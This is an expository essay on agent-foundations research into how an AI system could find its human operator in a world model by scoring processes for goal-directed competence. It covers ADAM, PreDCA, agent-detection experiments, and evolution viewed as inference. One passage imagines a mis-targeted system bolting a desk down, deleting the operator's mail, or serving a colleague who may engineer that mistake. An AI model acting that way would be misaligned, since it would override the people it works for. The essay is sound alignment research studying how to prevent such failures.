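# Non-human processes that would score as highly competent agents in a world model

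## The problem of finding the operator in a world model

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that tries to define mathematically what an agent is, roughly something that acts in pursuit of a goal. In some of the field's proposals, an AI system would get its goal from its operator, the human it should serve, rather than from a goal its designers wrote down. The system would search its model of the world for agents, score each by how well it pursues some goal, work out which one is its operator, and adopt that person's goal. This search can go wrong because companies, markets, natural selection and other AI systems also get results, and some of them might score higher than the operator.

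The problem arises even in an ordinary office. An operator at a keyboard switches on a new AI system, which sees the room through a camera on the desk. Another supplier's AI assistant sorts mail and drafts replies on the operator's laptop. A colleague works next door. The company that employs them both owns the building, and a stock market prices the company's shares.

After some weeks the new system has a good world model, a representation of what exists and how it behaves, which it uses to predict and plan. The model includes the operator, along with the assistant, the company and the market, because all of them affect the input from the camera and keyboard. But nothing in the model is labeled "operator".

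### What a search needs

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for every history of observations. The operator's policy covers both what the operator typed on Monday and what they would have typed if the screen had gone blank. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and an agent can have one even if nobody has thought of it as a formula.

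A policy has inputs and outputs, and someone has to specify where they are by drawing a boundary between the process and its surroundings. For a person, the right boundary is far from obvious. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, asks whether a human's inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical potentials at the surface of the brain, or of the cortex alone, and whether inner monologue counts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the difficulty to the way most theories of rational action treat every agent like a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. Real agents are inside the world they act on and made of the same stuff, so nothing marks where their inputs and outputs are.

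Fixing a boundary doesn't settle which side of it to call the agent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines three channels over a single interface: one that predicts observations from actions, one that predicts actions from observations, and one for the joint process. It constructs the same kind of optimal model for each. If the boundary is drawn around the operator, both the operator and the rest of the office turn inputs into outputs.

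Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies an object. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" has a much shorter description than the position of every atom in the room.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. A detector judges whether the operator did well by comparing what happened with what would have happened under other policies. *PreDCA*, Leake's 2022 summary of an earlier version of Kosoy's proposal, also uses counterfactuals to decide which programs the world contains. For example, suppose a program that tests whether 2^82,589,933 − 1 is prime returned "false" instead of "true". If the world would then look different, something in the world is running that program.

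Counterfactuals are probably the shakiest of these notions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent certain of its next action cannot use ordinary conditional probability to work out what any other action would bring, because the calculation divides by zero. A world model that predicted the operator's every keystroke with certainty would have the same problem for any other keystroke.

### Why search for agents at all

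Designers could more simply define the operator as whoever appears on the camera or types at the keyboard, but the system receives only pixels and key events, and would still have to pick out the person from their other causes. Kosoy worries that if we connect sensors to a human's muscles and send the signals to an AI, the AI may learn a pointer to the sensors instead of the muscles.

A capable learner may model the process that produces its training labels instead of the concept the labels are meant to teach, because the process can fit the data better. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, imagines designers who want to teach a system what a strawberry is. One person puts objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry on a pedestal. "Whatever makes someone press the button" fits the training record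 as well as "strawberry" does, and better once the record contains mistakes. If the second person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, a theory about the button can explain the press, but a theory about strawberries cannot. A system with the button theory could then satisfy it with a plastic strawberry, or with a small robot that presses the button. Experiments would not correct the system, because every press would confirm the theory.

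The same problem arises in the office. The operator's sleeve might brush a key, or the operator might paste in a paragraph that the assistant wrote. "The source of these key events" accounts for both cases correctly and "what the person in the chair wants" does not, so the concept that predicts the input better is worse at identifying the operator. Arbital allows for engineering fixes, such as training rules that keep everything the system learns about the button-presser in one place. It also warns that a system forbidden to use an explanation can still encode the psychology of the person at the button as a very complicated property of the strawberry.

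An agent detector is a procedure that takes a world model and returns the agents in it, with a score and a utility function for each. Its definition does not refer to a camera or keyboard, so the search can begin without pointing to the operator. Kosoy proposes building one from an account of which computations the universe is running and a measure of which of those computations are agents. The detector is one part of computational superimitation, Kosoy's proposal to detect the operator and pursue the operator's goals more capably. Searching for the operator's program also has an advantage over recording the operator's behavior, because the program determines what the operator would do even in situations that never arose. Kosoy admits to not knowing how any of this would turn out for an actual human brain.

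### The intentional stance

Most detectors derive from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how one might predict the moves of a chess computer. One could trace its currents using the laws of physics, which Dennett called the physical stance, or follow its program and assume that it runs as designed, which he called the design stance. Both are impractical against a good machine, but one can still predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win, knows the position and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It involves treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) applied the method to clams, thermostats and even lightning, and held that anything whose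 behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. On Dennett's view, people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

That last step makes a detector possible, since a computer can measure predictive success. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a mechanism that maps inputs to outputs with describing it as pursuing a goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a mechanism, and a thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The mechanical description of the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is an enormous list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas the goal description takes one line, "it wants to win at Go". However, Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs, which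 is a good part of the work in the office.

### Why competence is the thing to look for

If the operator would like a quieter office but never does anything about it, no record of the operator's behaviour could reveal the wish. An observer can infer a goal only from behaviour that serves it, and the better the behaviour serves the goal, the harder it is to attribute the match to luck. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalises this idea and illustrates it with a mouse and a piece of cheese. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese gives strong evidence that it is after cheese. One that turns the right way four times in five gives weaker evidence, and one that turns at random gives none. A system also cannot count as directed at an outcome it has no power to affect.

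A detector computes a competence score, which measures how much better a process does at some goal than chance would. It usually subtracts a penalty for complicated goals. Without the penalty, the score would be useless because, as Kosoy notes, any policy is perfect at the goal of following exactly that policy. *PreDCA* gives the example of a table, which excels at being exactly the table it is. That goal takes a very long description to specify, so the penalty cancels the table's success.

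Competence is only a proxy for having a goal. An unmotivated expert may do no better than a beginner who tries hard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a measure that accounts for a language model's capabilities, and scores on that measure differ from the model's plain performance.

Some researchers also doubt that any such score measures a fact about the system. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that every system can be interpreted, possibly trivially, as having goals and beliefs, and they stress that there is rarely only one such interpretation. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the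 Beholder*, conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it models. They argue partly from the difficulty of deciding how finely to specify a goal, such as whether a tennis player wants to win the match or to win it by a certain margin.

The proof is less damaging to a detector than it sounds. McGregor and colleagues' definition permits an interpretation in which every policy serves the goal equally well, but such a goal earns no competence score because chance does just as well. The tennis question is harder to dismiss, because a detector could find exactly the right person in the office and still be slightly wrong about what that person wants.

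### False positives and wrong agents

Dennett noticed early that the intentional stance can be applied to too many things. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett rejected this description because it predicts nothing we didn't already know. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit may be no better at its task, but it would change the price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. By this test, a thermostat alone is not an agent,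 although a thermostat together with its designers is.

The rock is a false positive, a process that the detector wrongly scores as an agent. A wrong agent is a real agent that is not the operator. The colleague next door is one, and the assistant on the laptop may well be another. Kosoy's list of agents that the AI should not serve includes animals, aliens, other AIs, the AI's own descendants and humans who lived in the past.

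Mistaking a non-human process for the operator has different consequences from mistaking another person for the operator. Suppose the detector picks the desk and infers that its goal is to stay where it is. The new system bolts the desk to the floor, stops people from moving it and, if it can, reinforces the building. Nobody wanted this, and nobody benefits. If the detector picks the assistant and infers that its goal is an empty inbox, the system deletes the operator's mail faster than the operator can read it. If it picks the colleague, the colleague gets what they want, which may include the operator's job. Unlike a desk, another agent can gain from being mistaken for the operator, so a clever one has a reason to cause the mistake.

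The two errors, false positives and wrong agents, also need different remedies. A simplicity penalty or a test for adaptation will remove desks and rocks, but not the colleague, who passes every test of agency and should. Making the detector more accurate may raise the scores of wrong agents. To exclude them, the system needs information about which agent it is supposed to serve. That information will not remove false positives by itself, because the desk and the keyboard are closer to the machine than the person is. It is unclear which of the two errors choosing the market would be.

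### Why the operator need not come first

There is no reason to expect the operator to top the list. As Dennett says, no one is perfectly rational or immune to forgetting and fatigue. The operator reads slowly, sleeps, and is good at a few things, while the assistant handles mail all night. The penalty for complicated goals puts the operator at a further disadvantage. "Keep the inbox empty" is short, but the operator wants a finished report, a raise, a safe trip home, children who do well at school and much else, and each goal adds bits.

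Mistaken beliefs also make the operator harder to identify. If it sells shares because of a false rumour, it looks either bad at making money or good at losing it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites proofs that a mismatch between an agent's beliefs and the world strictly limits what anyone can infer about its goals.

The score also has no term for being human. Dennett said explicitly that the intentional stance works regardless of what a system is made of, where it came from, or whether it is conscious or belongs to the moral community. A detector needs that neutrality to find an unfamiliar agent, but it also means that being human gives the operator no advantage over a company.

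Kosoy defends including the operator on the list against critics who would say that humans are inconsistent and have no utility function. Kosoy argues that asking whether an AI is good for us already assumes that we have values, at least approximately. Astronomers likewise use the sun's centre of mass without trouble, although it is not perfectly well defined. This is a fair defence of treating the operator as an agent, but it doesn't raise the operator's rank on the list.

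Picking the top scorer would therefore be a poor way to find the operator. In *PreDCA*, the operator's competence should instead fall within the range expected of humans, and a score far above that range counts against a candidate. A colleague in the next room would also fall within that range, so this test alone doesn't distinguish the operator from other people.

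## How an agent detector scores competence

Kosoy's earliest competence score imagines taking the operator out of the chair and putting a random policy there instead. Everything outside the boundary stays as it was. The random policy gets the operator's inputs and produces outputs where the operator would have. The detector then works out how probable it is that a random policy would do at least as well as the operator at some goal U. Kosoy takes minus the logarithm of that probability and calls the result g:

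g = −log₂ Pr[a random policy achieves at least as much U as the actual policy]

The result is in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The detector then subtracts K(U), the description length of the goal.

Suppose one random policy in a million would keep the inbox as empty as the assistant on the laptop does. Then g is about 20 bits, because 2^20 is roughly a million. If the goal "keep the inbox empty" costs 12 bits, 8 bits are left. (A real goal would cost far more than 12 bits, since the description has to define an inbox, but the arithmetic would be the same.)

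Kosoy uses the same subtraction to compare possible goals. The probability that a process has a given goal is proportional to 2 raised to the power of that goal's net score, so one extra bit doubles the odds. "Keep the inbox empty except for messages from the boss" might take 9 more bits to describe than "Keep the inbox empty". The longer goal is then the better description only if it makes the assistant's success more than 512 times harder to match by chance.

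The words "at least as much" in the definition prevent a process from scoring as competent at a goal on which every policy does equally well, such as "let the sun rise tomorrow". Because ties count, the probability is 1, g is zero, and the net score is negative. If the formula counted only policies that did strictly better, the probability would be zero, g would be infinite, and everything in the office would score as highly competent at making the sun rise.

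### Why a table should score nothing

The penalty for complicated goals should stop a table from scoring highly at the goal of being exactly the table it is. Whether it does depends on what counts as a "random policy", which the formula doesn't define.

Suppose random policies choose every output by flipping coins, and a full record of what the table does in a year fills a million bits. A random policy matches the record with probability 2^−1,000,000, so g is a million. But the table does almost nothing, so a program of perhaps 500 bits can reproduce the whole record, and the goal "produce exactly this record" takes only slightly more bits to specify. Subtracting that from g leaves more than 999,000 bits, so the table scores as a highly competent agent. The same problem arises with people. Once someone has taken more yes-or-no actions than it takes bits to specify their brain, "act exactly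 as this brain would" can become their best-scoring goal.

Drawing random programs instead of random outputs solves this problem. A policy whose shortest program is 500 bits long then has a probability of about 2^−500 of being drawn. The table's g falls to about 500, and the penalty for the goal is still about 500, so the net score is roughly zero. The two terms cancel in the same way for any process paired with the goal of behaving exactly as it does.

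The table could also have a much simpler goal, such as "stay put", but g is small then as well, because "do nothing" is one of the shortest programs and so random programs stay put quite often.

### From Legg and Hutter's measure to ADAM

These scores derive from a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The measure is a policy's average reward across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, gets the highest possible score.

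*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* identifies two limitations of the Legg–Hutter score. The score assumes that the agent receives reward as an input, but neither the operator nor a company receives a number measuring how well it is doing. It also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, because an environment that is simple to program on one machine may be complicated on another. This choice hardly matters for description length itself, which changes by at most a fixed number of bits between machines. The score has no comparable guarantee, and even AIXI can behave terribly with a badly chosen machine.

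Kosoy's later measure drops the reward input and searches for a goal instead. Its name is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. For a policy π it is:

ADAM(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is over every policy π′ that does at least as well as π at the goal U, given the beliefs M. M is a universal Turing machine, and environments with shorter programs on that machine are considered more probable. If the shortest program that does at least as well as π is 300 bits long, and the goal and beliefs together take 120 bits to describe, the score is 180.

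ADAM thus measures how hard it is to program a policy's success, whereas g measures how hard it is to match that success by luck. The two measures are close if matching by luck means drawing programs at random, because short programs dominate such a draw. Kosoy lists several variants and leaves open whether they always agree to within a constant. Including M also somewhat reduces the penalty for an operator with mistaken beliefs. The detector can interpret a foolish-looking sale of shares as a sensible response to an unusual view of the world, although the description of that view counts against this interpretation.

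A policy can never score more than its description length, because the policy is always one of the candidates for π′. Kosoy therefore reads the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A thermostat can't score highly, however steady it keeps the room's temperature, because "heat when the room is below 20 degrees" is such a short program. AIXI scores infinity, because no program does as well, and computable policies can reach any finite level. Changing the reference machine alters the score by only a bounded amount, which is not true of the Legg–Hutter measure.

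Because of the ceiling, a nearly perfect agent could score about as badly as a thermostat, since some excellent optimisers are short programs. "Try every possible plan and carry out the best" takes few bits beyond the description of the goal, so very little is left after subtracting the goal. Kosoy accepts the point and regards this version of ADAM, which ignores computing time, as a toy model. A realistic version would count running time as well as length. Trying every plan would then take far too long, and doing well would require a longer and cleverer program.

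Much about ADAM is still conjecture. Flipping coins is an easy way to produce a policy with a long description, since most long strings of coin flips have no short program. Kosoy conjectures that such a policy will almost never have a high ADAM score. If this is wrong, random noise could look like an agent. A machine with n internal states can score at most about n log n bits, the space needed to write out its rules, and nobody knows whether any such machine comes close to that limit.

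### Finding the computations to score

ADAM scores policies, but a world model may contain only particles and fields, so a detector first has to find the policies in it. In Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis about the world jointly describes the physical state and the outputs of all possible programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then identifies which facts about programs are physically present under that hypothesis.

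Roughly, the transform makes the counterfactual test with the prime number precise. For each physical state, it finds the ways program outputs could have been different without making any physical difference. If a program's output could change while every atom stayed where it is, the world is not running that program. The transform also finds the inputs on which a program has run. For example, the world has run "the operator, faced with a blank screen" only if the screen went blank. The transform can therefore locate an agent without anyone first identifying a body or a keyboard.

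Kosoy uses infra-Bayesian hypotheses, each of which is a set of probability distributions, because they can leave a program's output open without assigning probabilities to the possible outputs. With ordinary probabilities, someone who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can't consider a world in which the answer is different, and the transform would count nearly every program as always running.

Researchers disagree about which computations the transform should count as running, especially for simulated characters. If that question has a good answer, the transform and ADAM together should form the agent detector that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes. A real detector could only approximate it, because no algorithm can compute description length in general.

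### Whether behaviour can reveal a goal

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what someone wants. They split a policy into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same actions.

Suppose the operator spends the morning writing a report. The operator might want to press exactly these keys and plan perfectly, want to avoid pressing them and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and just press keys. More observation will not show which explanation is right, because each can also fit whatever the operator does in the afternoon.

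Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation gives a sensible explanation no advantage. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. The silly explanations are already about that short. A sensible explanation, such as "wants a finished report but gets distracted and overestimates their typing", therefore cannot be much shorter than the silly ones, and it may be longer because it also has to separate the wants from the mistakes. The argument holds even if it is not longer.

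Kosoy's reply is to score goals instead of looking for the shortest complete explanation. ADAM fixes the planner in advance as something that does well at its goal, and a sensible goal scores highly if its description is much shorter than the programs needed to achieve it. All three silly explanations then score about zero. The goal of pressing exactly these keys takes as long to describe as the policy. If the agent wants nothing, every policy serves its goal equally well, so the shortest possible program does as well as the actual policy. If the operator wanted to avoid these keystrokes, the operator failed so completely that almost any program would do better.

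This answers those three explanations well, but it doesn't show that the best-scoring goal is the operator's real one. Kosoy proposed that all the candidate goals for a perfect agent would be equivalent in a certain sense, but has since marked the conjecture as false in its original form. One can change how much a goal values the results of an action the agent never takes, and the agent's policy will still be optimal. Kosoy thinks other versions of the conjecture may be true.

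It is harder to infer the goal of an imperfect agent. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a detector can presumably infer a goal more or less exactly only as the agent's score approaches infinity, and by then nobody can pursue the goal better than the agent already does. At any finite score, including the operator's, errors in the inferred goal may cancel the benefit of pursuing it more capably. Kosoy hopes that access to the operator's program, which contains more information than outward behaviour, will make the assumptions easier to satisfy.

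### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues' detector computes the probability of the observed behaviour twice, once averaged over many possible devices, which map inputs directly to outputs, and once averaged over many possible agents, which mostly choose the best action for some goal. Averaging over agents means it doesn't have to search for a single best goal. The detector starts with equal odds on the device and agent descriptions and updates those odds using Bayes' rule.

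This removes stones as false positives, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. Thermostats remain borderline cases.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the four balloons as its goal. A device's next move could depend only on what was directly in front of it and on its last move, which still allows about 280 trillion sets of rules. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves and ran the detector on its path.

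| What the triangle did | Verdict | Approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 11 to 1 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of agency than the perfect trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon was harder to reach, and the longer path offered more chances for a device to behave in a way that would identify it as a device. So even under a fair comparison, a system that does a big task badly can score higher than one that does a small task well.

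In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course. A version of the detector that allowed for changes of goal classified it as an agent with high confidence, while a version that assumed a single goal gave the device description a much higher probability. The single-goal version could therefore misclassify the operator, who might start an email, remember a phone call and then go for coffee. It would work much better for a company that spends the whole year on one goal.

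The method also needs an adjustment when the set of devices includes every possible program. A device can then contain a short piece of code that plans for any goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed amount of extra code. Penalizing devices for computing time prevents this. But if agents' planning time isn't penalized too, the method may classify almost everything as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of goals to compensate. This is reasonable, but it means the number of agents the method finds depends partly on the penalty someone chooses.

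### Measuring evidence of a goal

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a given goal, they find the most random policy that achieves each level of success an agent could reach. The detector selects the policy that best predicts the real system's behaviour, and the score is how much better that policy predicts than a uniform guess. Scores use natural logarithms, so a fair coin flip counts as 0.69 nats rather than 1 bit.

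If a mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best imaginary mouse does too, and its average log-probability for the real mouse's choices is −0.50. Guessing averages −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions.

The maximum score grows with the size of the problem. It is 6.9 for ten choices between two directions, and also for a single choice among a thousand options. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger problem gives more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, but it is less helpful for picking out the operator, whose job may involve fewer decisions than the stock market does.

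The researchers tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. Scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. They then kept the agent optimal and made its task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies could now do well at it. But the score stayed high when the detector had to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so the detector could infer that its goal was to reach only those.

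A detector can also identify the wrong goal because a policy that does as badly as possible at a goal scores as highly as one that does as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues describe a simple correction for this. They also prove that if an agent can affect its final goal only through an intermediate variable, it will seem at least as directed at that variable as at the goal. For example, if the operator earns money only to pay for a child's education, and can affect that education only through the money, the evidence that the operator wants money will be at least as strong as the evidence that the operator wants the child educated.

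The result also depends heavily on which variables the detector measures. A deterministic system is perfectly directed at its own outputs, so measuring a language model against the text it writes is not very informative. If the detector leaves out the variable the system is directed at, the score may be misleadingly low. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their opening moves lead them into different parts of the environment.

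Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition gives strange results when no action makes a difference. In a maze without cheese, a mouse scores zero for seeking cheese. Zero is also the highest possible score, so one could say that every mouse in the maze is seeking cheese as hard as possible. This seems to be a problem for anyone who divides a score by its maximum, but a minor one for a detector that ranks raw scores.

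The example with two mice poses a more serious problem, because each mouse sees what the other does and has to guess why. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. Working out either mouse's goal requires a theory of the other's goal, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem arises in an office, where many people are guessing at each other's motives.

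### Testing whether a system would adapt

All these scores can be wrong about a system that just happens to do the right thing. Kenton and colleagues point out that the comparison between agents and devices uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may classify a rock that fits a pipe perfectly as an agent. It also works poorly when a system has only a few possible behaviours, since they are all too short to compress further. Their own test changes the world and checks whether the system would change in response.

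A mouse stands on a patch of ice with a square on either side. It slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so choosing right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese is then usually on the left, and the mouse switches to the left after enough trials to learn this, it was responding to the consequences of its choice.

A further test changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that wants only cheese will then stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, so one that still adjusts must value being on a particular square. The algorithm repeats such tests for each pair of variables and returns a diagram of decisions and goals. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent always chooses optimally. Without those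 assumptions, the algorithm can report agents that don't exist.

Rocks and tables fail the test, and so does a thermostat considered apart from its designers. Most trained AI systems also fail because they stop adapting once training ends, but the training process that produced them passes. In the office, the detector might reject the assistant and identify its supplier's training process instead. Excluding false positives can therefore lead a detector to larger systems that nobody had considered as candidates.

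MacDermott and colleagues note that this test gives only a yes or no answer, and that someone must label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them. The test could rule out the furniture as a candidate but could not rank the operator against the company, because both would adapt.

### Proposals from 2026

*Artificial Empathy* (2026) replaces the explicit formula with an AI agent trained on an unrelated task. The system checks which parts of its surroundings it can predict from variations on the agent's own dynamics, and treats those parts as agents. It needs no labelled examples. However, such a detector may find whatever most resembles itself, which in the office might be the assistant rather than the person.

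Other researchers doubt that a detector should rely on behaviour or on a single number. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that judging agency by outward performance is circular, because it defines agency by the behaviour that was supposed to be evidence of it. Very different internal processes can produce the same performance, so the paper calls for evidence about mechanisms. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a neural network's internal activity. Such a classifier still has to learn from systems that somebody has already sorted into more and less goal-directed, and it does not determine how finely to specify the goal.

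*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a set of measures that make sense only when read together as a profile. A system could do well on one of them simply because it was unstable, or because somebody else had defined its task. According to the paper, being complex, adaptive or hard to predict doesn't make something an agent either. A profile might distinguish a person from a market when a single score could not. But a system that has to serve one operator must eventually choose which one, and a profile doesn't specify how to weigh the measures to make that choice.

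### What raises a score

The number of decisions can affect the score more than skill does. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the operator would score about 28 for making 40 yes-or-no decisions in a month and getting every one right. A company that made 10,000 such decisions and got only 55% right would score about 50. Dividing by the number of decisions would rank the operator above the company, but it would also give a reliable thermostat the same score as the operator.

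Repetition raises the score less under ADAM. If one short program handles all 10,000 decisions, the score cannot exceed the length of that program. Larger processes can still score higher when their decisions are varied. A company with lawyers, engineers and accountants can score much higher than any of its employees, because its policy takes a very large number of bits to describe.

A simple goal raises any score that penalises description length. If two processes achieve equally improbable results, but the goal of one takes 12 bits to describe and the goal of the other takes 500, the first scores 488 bits higher. "Increase this number" is a short description, and many organisations and machines are built around such a number. The detector may even do better by attributing a cruder goal to the operator than by describing the real one.

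A detector can also raise scores by choosing boundaries after seeing the results. For a single goal fixed in advance, a policy drawn at random has at most a 1 in 256 chance of reaching a g of 8 bits. A detector that tries thousands of goals will find some that fit by luck, and the penalty K(U) corrects for this search. The chance that a policy drawn at random scores 8 bits on even one goal after the penalty is still at most 1 in 256.

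But Kosoy's formula for g has no such penalty for the boundary. A detector could try arbitrary groups, such as the company, two of its customers and the weather in Lisbon, and keep whichever happened to do well at something. In 256 independent attempts, about one group should net 8 bits by luck, the same score as the assistant with its empty inbox. The natural remedy, subtracting the description length of the boundary as well, would remove the group that includes Lisbon's weather. But "everything the company owns" is a short description, probably much shorter than a description of a human brain's boundary.

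## Evolution by natural selection

The bacteria on the operator's keyboard are evolving. Copying errors produce slightly different types, and those that best survive dry air and cleaning spray leave the most descendants. A world model that predicted the keyboard in enough detail would include this process. A model that explained why there are people in the office would also include the much longer evolution of their eyes, hands and brains.

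### The boundary and the goal

A detector could treat the share of a population that carries each gene variant, or allele, as the output of natural selection in each generation. The inputs would be which individuals survived and reproduced. The goal would be fitness, which is the average number of descendants left by each organism of a given type. This goal can be stated very briefly, so the penalty for complicated goals would lower the score only slightly.

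The results of natural selection are very hard to match by luck. DNA has four letters, so each letter that selection fixes adds two bits. A gene with 500 letters that all had to be right would score 1,000 bits, compared with 20 for the assistant's empty inbox.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) compares selection with neutral evolution, in which organisms mutate and reproduce as before but no type has an advantage. Neutral evolution is biology's closest equivalent to a random policy. In one simulation, each of 40 individuals had 1,000 genes, and the good version of any gene raised fitness by 1%. Without selection, individuals carried about 500 good versions. With selection, they carried enough more to make the result differ from chance by 88 bits. Each gene contributed less than a tenth of a bit, so a detector that examined the genes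 one at a time could barely distinguish the result from chance.

Kosoy's ADAM, by contrast, would score selection much like a thermostat, because it caps a policy's score at its description length, and "copy whatever survives, with occasional errors" is a very short program. Specifying a bacterium's DNA directly would take a long program, but running the short one again would produce something about as fit. A version of ADAM that counted running time would probably rate selection higher, since the short program needs a great many generations to work. A detector could also include in the boundary all the genomes that selection has produced so far, which take a huge number of bits to describe, but then it would mostly measure the organisms' competence.

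### Selection as Bayesian updating

Biologists describe pure selection with the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ is the fitness of that type and f̄ is average fitness, the share in the next generation is:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄

Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis Hᵢ after some evidence E, has the same form:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

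In *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, Harper (2009) matches the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term. Each type's current share of the population corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence. Average fitness corresponds to P(E), the divisor that makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a tenth of the bacteria on a keyboard resist a cleaning spray and leave twice as many descendants as the rest. Average fitness is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so the resistant bacteria's share rises to 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18%. A detective who thought a suspect had a 10% chance of being guilty, then found evidence twice as likely if the suspect was guilty, would also arrive at 18%.

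In *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, Shalizi (2009) independently found the same correspondence. Shalizi likens Bayesian updating to selection in a fluctuating environment where no new variation ever appears. Under certain conditions, updating concentrates on the hypotheses that do best in the long run, which reduces diversity.

*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) splits each generation into a selection step, which is an exact Bayesian update, and a mutation step, which makes the result depart from Bayes' rule. The mutation step introduces new types, as happens in real populations. Selection only changes the shares of types already present, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero however fit it would have been.

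The parallel between the replicator equation and Bayes' rule is exact, but it is weak evidence of agency. Harper points out that the replicator equation needs no biological assumptions. It holds for anything that grows in proportion to its success, including the money of competing bettors in a market. Bayes' rule also describes how to revise beliefs but not how to act on them, so a weather station could update its forecasts perfectly without controlling anything.

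### Genes as learners

Someone who bets every day on one of several tipsters can use a learning method called multiplicative weights. The bettor starts with equal weights on all the tipsters, raises each weight according to how well that tipster did, and rescales so that the weights add up to 1:

wᵢ′ = wᵢ(1 + ηpᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(1 + ηpⱼ)

Here pᵢ is tipster i's latest payoff, and η controls how fast the weights change. With two tipsters, payoffs of 1 and 0, and η = 0.1, the better one's weight rises from 50% to 0.55 / 1.05, or about 52%. *Making the most of potential* shows that the rule becomes the replicator equation when η is extremely large.

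Chastain, Livnat, Papadimitriou and Vazirani showed in 2014 that a sexual population follows this rule when selection is weak. Each gene corresponds to a bettor, its alleles to the tipsters, and the allele frequencies to the weights. An allele's payoff is its average fitness across the gene combinations that contain it.

The method limits regret, which is the gap between a learner's total reward and the reward from always making the best single choice. *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (2015) extends the result to a more general model and stresses that the limit for each gene holds whatever the other genes do. However, *Game changing mutation* notes that Chastain and colleagues did not show that the process converges or that fitness rises at every step. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* describes a theory that selection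 in sexual populations favours alleles that do well in many combinations over the best combinations. A detector would therefore find a separate learner for each gene, and together the learners could miss the best result available to them.

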